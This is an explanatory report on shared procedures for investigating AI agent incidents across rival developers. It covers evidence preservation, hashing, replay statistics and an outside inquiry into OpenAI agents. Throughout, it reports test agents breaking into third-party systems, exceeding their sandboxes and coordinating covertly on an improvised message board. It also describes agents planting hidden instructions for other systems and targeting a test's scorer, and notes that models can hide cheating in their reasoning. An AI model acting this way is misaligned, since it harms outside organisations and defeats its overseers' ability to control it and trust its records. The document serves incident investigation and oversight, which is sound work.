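# Shared Procedures for Investigating AI Incidents Across Rival Developers

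## AI incidents and what it means to investigate one

An AI incident is an event in which the development, testing or use of an AI system causes harm or crosses a boundary its operator set. Software that misreads a medical scan can cause an incident, and so can a program that leaves a sealed test and ends up on somebody else's server. The second kind was repeatedly in the news in 2026. The companies that train the most advanced models, the developers, now run them as agents. An agent is a model with tools such as a command line or a web browser that works towards a goal for hours without a person approving each step. During tests in 2026, agents from four developers broke into computers of organisations that had no part in the tests.

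After an incident involving an AI agent, somebody has to establish what the agent did, which systems it accessed and why nothing stopped it. Developers have mostly done this work themselves, on their own terms. They compete for the same customers, staff and investors, so each has reasons to keep its records from the others.

### Who or what crossed the line

The most careful definitions so far come from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in October 2026. The guide uses "SI", for super intelligence, where most people would write "advanced AI".

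NIST, NSA and CISA define a *control incident* as a significant action by an agent that neither its operator nor any adversary directed, and that breaches the rules or safeguards the operator relies on to limit the task or keep people in charge. These limits may be implicit, and the event counts even if no one outside the company is affected. A *near-miss* is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

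The agencies compare control incidents with the older idea of a cybersecurity incident, which in US law is roughly an event that endangers information or a computer system without lawful authority. The system is the target in a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI is the source in a control incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's database, but an agent that makes unauthorised payments may cause a control incident without hacking anything.

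Suppose an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, which is a prompt injection. NIST, NSA and CISA treat the resulting actions as instructed, so those actions are not the primary cause of a control incident, however bad the damage. The investigator should therefore look for an attacker.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the other case, which is real. A model under test at Anthropic was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there, a total of 20 times in May and August. The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems. There was no attacker and arguably no cybersecurity incident, but the case fits the new definition well, and the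 cause must lie in the model, its instructions or its test environment.

The distinction between instructed and uninstructed actions is harder to draw when agents interact with other agents. The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how, in July, an agent being tested there tried to plant hidden instructions where it reasoned that other automated systems might find and execute them. AISI found no resulting harm. But if a company's coding assistant had obeyed, its actions would presumably have counted as instructed, even though the agent instructing it was acting uninstructed. The company would have investigated the event as a prompt injection, while AISI investigated the same event as a control incident. Because the label can depend on what the investigation finds, it is risky to let the label decide who investigates.

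### Sharing, reporting, responding, investigating

People use the terms "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" loosely, which causes problems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the three. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Information sharing* is continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, usually before anything has gone wrong. The Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to do this in March 2025. *Incident reporting* is formally notifying an authority after an event that meets set criteria, typically because a law requires it. *Incident response* is containing the problem and recovering from it, in real time and under pressure.

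The Forum treats root-cause analysis as a part of response that outside consultants may help with. *Investigating*, the work of establishing what happened and why, is better kept separate, because it may have barely begun when the trouble stops and responders can finish.

OpenAI's technical report on its July incident describes how a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the company's research network on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. The agents in it were using an internal store of software packages, called Artifactory, as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the store offline, and the next day responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it down, preserved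 its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over two days they blocked the vulnerable paths, and they reported the flaw to the store's maker. Testing resumed on 7 July.

The work of those two days was respectable as incident response, but it failed to investigate the most important question, which was what the agents had been writing to one another and when they had started. It later turned out that they had started on 12 May. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see the significance of the message board. On 8 July agents reached the public internet through the same software, and by 11 July they were inside the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

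Reporting can also interfere with investigation. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a deadline that assumes a finished root-cause analysis will produce premature and unreliable reports. The point is sound, although the Forum has an interest in making it because it speaks for companies that would have to file those reports.

### The incidents of 2026

Most of the year's known cases come from cyber evaluations. In these tests, a developer or an outside tester switches off the usual filters against misuse and measures how well a model can attack computers. In a common format called capture-the-flag, the model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a piece of secret text.

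Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), posted on 30 July, covers three break-ins, and Anthropic added a fourth in a later, longer assessment. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described what two outside testers had found. Cybersecurity Docket's *Meta*, a reposted Guardian story, includes Meta's statement, and Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) reported Google's confirmation. Irregular, a security company and one of the two testers, gave its own account in *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

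| Whose model | What happened | Who discovered it | How long until the affected party was told | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents in an internal test compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, 11–13 July | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI tied its own agents to it on 20 July | 7 days after the intrusion ended | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Three models broke into three organisations during outside tests, the earliest in April | Anthropic, on 24 July, searching 141,006 test runs | 3 days after discovery for the two it could reach; three to four months after the earliest runs | Anthropic |
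| Anthropic | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems, January | Anthropic, in August | At least six months | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | A model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government site, May and August | Anthropic reported it to the government | No date given; public in October | Hoefer |
| Anthropic | A model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police, July | Anthropic, in late September | Two to three months; police heard in early October | Hoefer |
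| OpenAI | A model exploited a real website that shared a fictional target's name | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | By 4 August | OpenAI |
| Meta | A model exploited a flaw in an outside service | Irregular told the developers in late July | Irregular confirms notice but gives no date | Cybersecurity Docket; Constantin; Irregular |
| Google | Gemini broke into three company systems, May | Irregular told the developers in late July | Irregular confirms notice but gives no date | Constantin; Irregular |
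| Anthropic and OpenAI, under test at UK AISI | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, 25–28 July; 17 were by Anthropic's Mythos 5 | AISI's security team, on 28 July | AISI told GitHub, the code-hosting site involved, before publishing; its post was out by 4 August | AISI; OpenAI |

Each delay consists of the time taken to notice the incident and the time taken to tell others about it. Where both are known, noticing took much longer. Anthropic took about three months to discover that something had happened, then three days to tell the organisations it could reach. The Philadelphia police complained of a delay of roughly two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic knew. A reporting deadline counted from discovery would have changed little in either case.

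Victims can't be relied on to notice incidents either. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the activity. In *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, Gallagher, Manson and Robertson quote Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, as saying that "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them". The table therefore lists only incidents that somebody looked for or stumbled on, and then chose to disclose. The true number could be much higher.

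### What one company cannot see

A developer investigating itself has the best access to the evidence but can still miss things. Anthropic's July search relied on an AI agent to pick out suspicious runs, and it missed a set of transcripts (the records of individual runs) in which the model also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August only because they were assembling files for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. That led them to discover the January break-in. Anthropic then ran a far wider scan of about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

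Anthropic revised its explanation as well as the count. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their disposition to act as their makers intend. It reasoned that the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise because their prompts said they had no internet access. Anthropic withdrew much of this after re-running the models from points in the original transcripts with the evidence altered. Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious software to a public package registry, kept attacking even when the researchers made it clearer that the setting was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now speaks of biased reasoning and recklessness, and concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote. It deserves credit for the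 correction, but the first version was the one reported around the world, and no outsider had been able to check it.

Investigators sometimes need evidence that another company holds. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials, and its investigators had come across the address of OpenAI's package store. For several days, each company had held part of the evidence about the same incident. In the AISI tests, the evidence involved rival developers' models. OpenAI reports that its model reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. AISI could see the connection because it ran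 both models, but neither developer could have reconstructed it from its own model's transcripts.

Irregular's tests are the strongest example, because the cause involved more than one company. Irregular builds attack scenarios and runs developers' unreleased models through them. In one scenario, the model had to help a malicious employee get into a company's production database. Irregular's engineers made up a company name, checked it against real ones and missed a little-known domain that matched. The test environment had an open internet connection, although the models had been told it had none. In a handful of runs, the models targeted the real domain, and some reached a real database. Irregular puts the rate at under 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and these events often happened hundreds of steps into a run. A developer reading only its own runs might therefore see one or none.

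Anthropic named Irregular on 30 July, and OpenAI did so on 4 August. Meta followed within days, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. The evidence linking Google to Irregular is Irregular's confirmation, reported by Constantin, that the breaches at all four developers were part of the same issue. The Hugging Face break-in started inside OpenAI's own environment, and AISI ran its own tests, so neither belongs to this group.

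OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic alerted Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about a separate break-in by OpenAI's own models. No procedure required any of these steps, and if Anthropic had not decided to search, the other developers might have remained unaware of the problem. The public found out more gradually. In early August Irregular declined to tell Martin whether other clients were affected, and Google's case became public only in mid-September. Irregular says it waited to publish its own post until its customers had made their announcements, out of respect for their processes. That is understandable for a supplier, but it kept the company with the widest view of the problem from describing it early.

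The published accounts are still not fully consistent. Irregular traces the shared issue to a single scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios that had the same open connection. Irregular stresses that it gave the models the internal addresses of their target and never told them to go outside, while Anthropic stresses that the prompts set no limit on where to search. They also disagree about what the episode reveals. Irregular thinks it shows nothing notable about any particular model, since the real site was so poorly defended that most advanced models could have broken in. Anthropic found that its Opus 4.7 had recognised the target as a real company and attacked it anyway, almost never questioning whether it had permission.

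Comparing the four developers' transcripts from the same scenario to see which models stopped would go a long way towards settling this, but no developer can do that alone. The network logs would also help, if they exist. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, has asked Anthropic twice whether anyone at either company noticed odd outbound traffic before 23 July, and whose job it was to read the logs. The company's reply to the first letter did not address the question. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* raises a corresponding problem for every customer of a shared tester, which is whether the tester can identify whose runs were exposed to a fault that comes to light months later.

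Irregular concluded that companies should exchange transcripts only under a framework set up in advance, but nobody had one in July. The problem is whether rival developers can agree on one way of investigating before the next incident, and what would make them follow it when the incident is their own and the findings are likely to hurt them.

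## The evidence an AI incident leaves and how to preserve it

Rival developers can compare their investigations only if they have kept comparable records. An agent's run leaves traces in half a dozen places, held by different organisations, and some disappear within weeks. Any common procedure therefore has to begin by specifying which records to keep.

### What each record can prove

The *transcript* holds the agent's instructions, outputs and actions in order, which makes it the best evidence of what the agent tried to do. It is weaker evidence of what those actions did. For example, an agent may send a command to a remote server, get an error message and move on, even though the command worked.

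Some transcripts include the *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while reasoning before it acts. It is the most direct evidence of why an agent did something, and it can be frank. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent wrote out its plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. It also cites research showing that the written reasoning does not always match what produced the action, and that a model can learn to hide its cheating if training penalises it for writing about cheating. An investigator therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model to judge how reliable its chain of thought is. OpenAI seems to accept that training matters in this way, as its guidelines of 29 September recommend that the automated graders used in training never see the model's reasoning, according to a summary in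 The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

*Tool and network logs* come from the software around the model, such as the browser or the internet gateway. They can show whether a connection left the test environment, when, and to which address. They can also include failed attempts, which may be the only sign of a near-miss when an agent repeatedly tries a forbidden connection and is blocked each time.

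The *instructions and surrounding software* include the system prompt, which is text the developer places before every conversation, and the scaffolding, which is code that passes the model's outputs to its tools and returns the results. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed a change to the system prompt, which investigators could not have found by reading users' messages.

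*Model weights* are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves. With a copy of the weights from the day of the incident, an investigator can run the model again instead of relying only on written accounts of it.

*Training and change records* matter when the cause lies in how the model was trained or updated. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company said that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination, which a transcript of one flattering conversation could not have revealed.

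The last source of evidence is the *affected party's own logs*. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues that investigators should treat an agent's account of itself as only a claim, because the system receiving the agent's actions writes its own log. Mitiga benefits commercially when victims are worried, but the point is right. These logs exist only if the agent reached somebody else's system, which by the co-founder's count happened in about half of the roughly 30 cases that developers disclosed between July and October. Many companies also delete detailed logs in less time than developers have taken to notice, confirm or report incidents. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and Google needed about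 four months to confirm one in May.

### From records to causes

Investigators can't explain an incident from its records until they know what to look for. For incidents involving AI agents, the framework by Ezell and colleagues is a good place to start. It borrows from aviation, where investigators trace a crash from the crew's error back through working conditions and supervision to the habits of the organisation. The framework sorts causal factors into three classes.

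*System factors* are the training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding, which stay the same across uses of the agent. *Contextual factors* vary between uses and include how clear the task was, which tools the agent had and whether they worked, and what information it came across, including hidden instructions. *Cognitive errors* are flaws in how the agent acted given these factors. It may overlook or misunderstand something, choose badly, or carry out a good choice wrongly. The term covers only observable behaviour, and the framework doesn't assume that agents think as people do.

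Most incidents will have causes in more than one class. In Anthropic's visa case, the broken practice form was a contextual factor and the choice of the live site was a cognitive error. Other developers would most like to know whether there was also a system factor, such as training that rewarded finishing a task by any means, but the transcript can't show this.

Ezell and colleagues try the framework on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. But an outsider can't tell from the public advisories whether Copilot misidentified the hidden instructions as the user's or identified them as foreign and followed them anyway. These two failures presumably need different repairs. Copilot's activity logs, its reasoning and the change records for its defences would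 help to tell them apart and let an outsider judge whether the repair was adequate.

The framework separates what a developer should report by default from what it should keep in case an investigator asks. A report should name the exact model version, the tools and their permissions, and harmless settings such as the random seed, and it should include redacted logs. The developer should *retain* a good deal more:

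- complete inputs and outputs for the model and for every component around it, with timestamps and anonymised user and session identifiers
- a change log for each model version, covering data, feedback, learning methods and scaffolding
- for each tool, how the agent got access, what it attempted, which errors came back, and what state the tool was in before, during and after

An investigator could then request the full logs, the training documentation and the tool records. If the incident is serious enough, Ezell and colleagues propose that the developer also give access to the scaffolding code and the model itself, in the same version and environment as during the incident.

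Developers may not keep these records long enough for an investigation. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after it detected a breach of its usage rules. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered approved customers agreements to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep records for an initial period that they can extend, and for longer when agents handle money or sensitive accounts. Customers' privacy is a good reason to keep records only briefly, but it matters less for the test incidents of 2026, because the developer or its contractor wrote the prompts. Those records can still expose the victim's data, because an agent that reads a real database copies part of it into its transcript.

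*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem from a security perspective. It draws on 23 experts to work out what a report should contain when somebody attacks an agent, and it adds several items to the older framework. Investigators need a record of every read and write to the agent's memory, the notes it stores and consults later, because an attacker can plant something there long before it has any effect. They also need a record of delegation, which covers who started the task and under whose identity and permissions the agent made each tool call. The report should also include the messages between agents and describe the agent's autonomy both as designed and in practice, because it matters whether a person pressed "approve".

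The list also suits control incidents, as its authors note with the OpenAI and Anthropic cases in mind. When agents used OpenAI's package store as a message board, each agent's transcript would have held only its own part of the conversation, so an investigator would have to join many transcripts to read the whole. Putting the messages in order would also take work, because the clocks on different machines may differ. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that every component can work as expected while their interaction causes harm, so it is a mistake to keep only the records of the component that seems at fault.

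They leave open which fields should be mandatory and how long before and after an event to log. EU law requires logs to be kept for at least six months where its logging duties apply, but it doesn't prescribe fields for tool calls, memory or delegation. Anthropic discovered its January break-in in August, by which time a developer that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have had the logs from January.

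### The ten US practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published a voluntary guide with ten practices that cover every stage of an incident. It builds on NIST's general incident-response guide, which was finalised in April 2025 (NIST, 2025).

The first two practices cover preparation. Operators should give agents only the access the task needs, restrict their network connections to an approved list, run drills and bring in outside auditors. Practices three and four cover detection. Operators monitor the model, its software, the host machine and the network, then test the monitors by attacking them. In practices five and six, operators respond by preserving the evidence and shutting the activity down. In practice seven, they check that containment works before restarting anything. The last three practices cover telling affected parties, the government and the public.

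National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a summary by lawyers, details the fifth practice. Operators should preserve model weights, intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), environments, sandbox and network logs, and rejected actions and tool calls. They should keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that are complete enough to reconstruct what the agent did and the reasoning it wrote. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family than the one that caused the incident should cross-check them. Operators should also check whether similar agents were involved or have the same failure.

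Ezell and colleagues would want most of this, but the limit on preservation could cause trouble. Operators need to keep these things only to the extent necessary to investigate the incident, and they have to judge that extent at the start, when they know least. OpenAI's responders, for instance, missed the significance of the agents' message board in early July. A better default would be to keep everything until someone outside the response team agrees it is safe to delete.

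The cross-checking rule is new and sensible. A model may well share blind spots with other models in its family, and developers increasingly need models to read the records because there are too many for people to read alone. Brian Kuan, a developer of logging software, counts roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face intrusion, which would take a person twelve days without sleep to read at one action a minute. But for Anthropic or OpenAI, the obvious model from another family belongs to a competitor. They could instead run an openly released model on their own machines, though it may be worse at reading the records. A shared procedure could settle which model to use.

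Some of the practices also conflict. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure, meaning machines that the operator discards after a run, so that an agent can't leave anything hidden on them. But discarding a machine also destroys any evidence on it. Similarly, National Law Review lists rebuilding compromised environments under practice six, and responders who rebuild first will destroy the evidence they are supposed to keep under practice five. Copying the environment before discarding or rebuilding it resolves the conflict, though it requires storage and causes some delay. Responders shouldn't wait for the copy before stopping the agent.

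There is still no common format for this evidence. Participants at a NIST workshop in May asked for one and for better ways to preserve evidence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says the agency will examine how logging should change, which could lead it to update its log-management guide to cover the origin of data and forensic evidence.

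### Where the classical rules stop working

Digital forensics, the examination of computers for evidence, has had settled rules for decades. ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard from 2012, covers how to identify, collect, acquire and preserve digital evidence. When investigators seize a laptop, for example, they record who took it, when, and everyone who handles it afterwards. This record is called the *chain of custody*. They copy the disk bit for bit and compute a *cryptographic hash* of the original and the copy. A hash is a short fingerprint of the data that changes if even one character changes, so matching hashes show that the copy is exact. The investigators lock the original away and work on the copy. An expert for the other side can repeat the examination and should get the same result.

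Much of this carries over to AI, because transcripts, logs and weights are files, and anyone who holds a file can hash it. Hashing is especially useful between rivals because a hash reveals practically nothing about the content. A developer could give an outside body the hash of a model's weights on the day of an incident and keep the weights to itself. If the developer later let an investigator test the model, the investigator could use the hash to check that nobody had swapped it.

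In a log that keeps growing, each line can carry the hash of the line before it, so that changing an old line breaks every link that follows. Kuan's open-source tool, described in Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026), works this way. The chain can't prove that the log is complete, because someone who controls the whole log can delete an embarrassing day and recompute the links. To prevent this, an outside witness must regularly store the number of records and the latest hash. Kuan hopes to sell such a service, but competing developers could do it for one another, since a witness would learn little more from the two numbers than how busy an agent has been. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend write-once storage for transcripts, which guards against later edits, but outsiders must still trust the company that owns the storage.

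Three features of AI systems cause problems that hashing can't solve. The most familiar is that *outputs vary between runs*. Models usually pick each word partly at random. Fixing the random seed helps, but small rounding differences on busy servers can still change a word, and one early change can alter the rest of a run of several hundred steps. An expert who honestly repeats the examination may therefore get a different result.

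*Models change or disappear* as well. A developer may retrain a model, edit its system prompt, replace a filter or withdraw the model, and the product name may stay the same. Evidence outside the developer's systems can also change. For example, if an agent broke into a website, the owner may since have repaired it.

The last difficulty is that the system under investigation may have written some of its own records. Human intruders tamper with logs, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an agent may do the same if someone has programmed or compromised it to. The usual defence, which the US agencies recommend, is to keep logs where the agent can't reach them. But even without tampering, the agent writes part of its own record. A perfect chain of custody can establish that the agent wrote a sentence at a certain time, but not that the sentence is true. Investigators therefore need at least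 one record that the agent did not write, such as a gateway log or the victim's log, to check the rest against.

### What a failed replay proves

Since a single repeat means so little, investigators have to run the model many times, and how many depends on how rare the behaviour is. Suppose an agent leaves its test environment in 2% of runs. The chance that one replay shows nothing is 0.98, and the chance that *n* replays in a row show nothing is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, the investigator needs that product to fall to 0.05 or less:

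*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

So it takes 149 replays. After 10, the chance of having seen nothing is still 82%, and after 50 it is 36%.

Investigators can also solve the same formula for the rate to find what a failure to reproduce the behaviour rules out. If the behaviour never appears in 149 replays, they can exclude, with 95% confidence, that it occurs in more than about 2% of runs. With 10 replays, they can exclude only rates above about 26%. A reported failure to reproduce is therefore close to worthless without the number of attempts, because it only sets an upper limit on the rate. It doesn't show that the incident never happened, which is a matter for the transcript and the victim's logs. Nor does it prove that a repair has worked. A behaviour that remains in 1% of runs would be missed by 149 replays more than one time in five, and a developer that runs 100,000 tests would see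 it about a thousand times.

Even the upper limit applies only to the conditions of the replay. If the original website is gone or the scaffolding has changed, the investigator is measuring a different situation, in which the true rate could be zero.

Full replays are impractical for the rarest incidents. Irregular put the rate of its stray attacks at under 1 in 10,000 simulations. Even at 1 in 10,000, an investigator would need about 30,000 replays to be likely to reproduce one, and many of those replays would be hundreds of steps long. Restarting the model from a saved point just before the harmful action, as Anthropic did when it re-examined its July findings, takes much less computation. This measures only how often the model takes the action once it is in that position, not how often it gets there. It also requires the model's full context at that step, which is a strong reason to keep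 complete logs rather than summaries.

Practice seven involves another kind of replay. According to National Law Review, operators can check that strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. The operator can feed the recorded actions to the new monitor without running the agent again. If the monitor follows fixed rules, one pass is enough.

### A minimum list

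The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tells ordinary organisations to retain at least prompts, outputs, tool calls and the queries that a model sends to a retrieval system. Developers of advanced models need to keep more, because their investigators may need to run the model again. The table below combines the two research papers with the fifth US practice. Its last column is a judgement about how strongly developers would resist showing each item to an outsider.

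| What to keep | What it helps to establish | Resistance to handing it over |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of the incident and of similar runs, with rejected actions | What the agent did and tried to do | Moderate: they reveal test methods and abilities, and may contain a victim's data |
| Raw chain of thought | The agent's written reasons | High: developers keep it secret, and a rival could train a model on it |
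| Tool, sandbox and network logs, stored out of the agent's reach | Whether and when an action left the test | Moderate: they expose the developer's internal network |
| Task instructions and tool permissions | What the operator asked for and allowed | Low |
| System prompt and scaffolding code | Whether the fault lay in the software around the model | High for the code |
| Memory changes and messages between agents | Where a plan or instruction came from | Moderate |
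| Weights and relevant checkpoints | Whether the behaviour recurs, and how often | Very high: they are the company's most valuable property |
| Hash of the weights, model version, seeds and settings | That a later test uses the same model | Low |
| Training and change records | Whether training made the behaviour likely | High |
| The affected party's logs | What happened at the other end | Low for the developer; the victim may object |
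| Custody record: who held what, all hashes, known gaps and deletions | Whether the other items are complete and unaltered | Low, unless the gaps are embarrassing |

Most of the items that best explain why an agent acted are ones that developers guard as trade secrets. Developers could still agree on what to preserve, because keeping a record concedes much less than disclosing it. Pustozerova and colleagues rightly treat the two as separate decisions. A developer could keep every item for at least a year, give the hashes to an outside party within days of an incident, and negotiate later over who may see the items themselves.

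## Independent access to a developer's records

Good records are of little use to anyone outside the company until an outsider can read them. After the break-ins of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to let outside researchers do so. People usually call this an independent investigation, but a developer can keep control of such an investigation in at least five ways:

- *Scope*: who decides which questions the investigators answer and which dates they cover
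- *Data*: who selects the transcripts and logs, and whether the investigators can check the selection
- *Redaction*: who can remove text from the findings, on what grounds, and whether readers learn that something is missing
- *Payment*: who pays for the staff and the computing
- *Publication*: who decides whether and when the findings come out

An investigator may be free in one of these respects and tightly restricted in another, so it makes more sense to assess each separately than to ask whether the inquiry as a whole was independent.

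### Three researchers at OpenAI

The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in is a good test because its report sets out the terms of the inquiry as well as the findings. The report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety research group Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

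The visits changed the explanation of the incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI had reported in July that its agents broke in to steal the solutions to a test. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. They concluded that the attacking agents mainly wanted information about how the test's automatic scorer worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, around 60 were mainly after the scorer and around 30 were mainly after solutions or other agents' runs. An AI model classified the motives, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. But if their conclusion is right, securing the solutions would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

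### Who chose the questions

On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question, which is the one most likely to shift some of the blame away from the company. It is still a reasonable question, because the test's makers estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into in the intended way, and agents given an impossible task tend to look for ways to cheat.

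The other six resemble questions on a much longer list that METR had published the day before, on 28 July. That list specified the access investigators would need.

| METR's list of July | The agreement with OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and in what conditions | Included |
| How the agents' reasoning developed | Included |
| Whether agents tried to deceive people | Included, as part of a question about concealment |
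| Whether copies of a model colluded | Included |
| Whether the incident was part of a broader pattern | Left out |
| Whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances | Left out |
| How training produced the behaviour, and how to correct it | Left out |
| Whether the developer's planned repairs would work | Left out |
| *Access:* run every model involved | The main model was unavailable |
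| *Access:* interview staff | Nine researchers |
| *Access:* search the training data for similar behaviour | Training was out of scope |

METR accepted in July that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner, so the first inquiry's narrow scope is understandable. But it left out the questions that other developers most need answered. A rival that trains its agents in a similar way would want to know whether its own training could produce the same behaviour. The report describes in great detail what OpenAI's agents did in one week of July, but explains very little about why OpenAI had ended up with agents that would do it.

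OpenAI also set the window, 26 June to 13 July. It said a model first gained administrator access to the package store on 26 June and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. Hugging Face's account and the transcripts support the end date, but the investigators had no mandate to check the start date, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The window left out the message boards that agents had used during training since May and the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

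That second omission also weakened the evidence from inside the window. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator rights that probably let them delete or edit old messages. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents materially altered the board, because the attempts they saw had failed and the agents had little reason to try. But the investigators could not rule it out without transcripts from those last days.

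### Who selected the data

On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. The investigators asked for more and got about 200 further transcripts, but they didn't get the full board until late on the last day. Its 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, made up more than 70,000 separate messages and files.

OpenAI had picked these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. This is a natural way to start, but it favors transcripts that contain an attack, so the sample is a poor basis for judging how many agents stayed out of it or what else the agents were doing.

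Wijk and colleagues then measured how much was missing from their transcripts by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI did the same with about 300 attack messages, traced a quarter of them, and estimated the true share at roughly 30%. The investigators therefore had a substantial draft on 7 August but had seen less than a third of the incident it described.

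| Visit | Transcripts available | How much of the activity they covered |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% of the attack messages |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A bit over 90% of all message-board activity |

The team said so in the draft, and OpenAI invited them back. It had declined a request for a broader dataset on 3 August because assembling one would take too long, but it now supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. The set contained every run of the test by the two models between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the address of the main message board.

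The investigators repeated the tracing on a fresh sample of 100 messages from the larger set. They found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases. In six more they found the agent but not the action, usually because the agent's transcript broke off early or had lost a stretch when its machine was reset. They could not trace the remaining message.

From this they concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. The best estimate is indeed 99%, but 100 messages is a small sample. Suppose the set had really lacked the authors of 4.7% of messages. The chance of drawing a sample with no more than one untraceable message would then have been

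0.953¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.047 × 0.953⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05

So the sample alone supports a claim of about 95% or more, with 95% confidence. The simple search rule gives some further reassurance.

The estimate has other limitations. It counts messages, so agents that posted more count for more, and an agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting anything would not affect it. It also covers only the main board. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through the package store, a figure the investigators found plausible but did not check carefully. Agents also exchanged some files on outside services.

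Even so, other investigators should copy this part of the inquiry first. It takes a sample of events from one record and looks for them in another, which works whenever two records overlap. In an incident without a message board, an investigator could sample connections from the network gateway's log and look for the matching transcripts. The method also gives outsiders an argument that a busy company finds hard to dismiss. The team got nowhere on 3 August when they complained that the data might be incomplete, but after they measured the shortfall, they got most of what they wanted within ten days.

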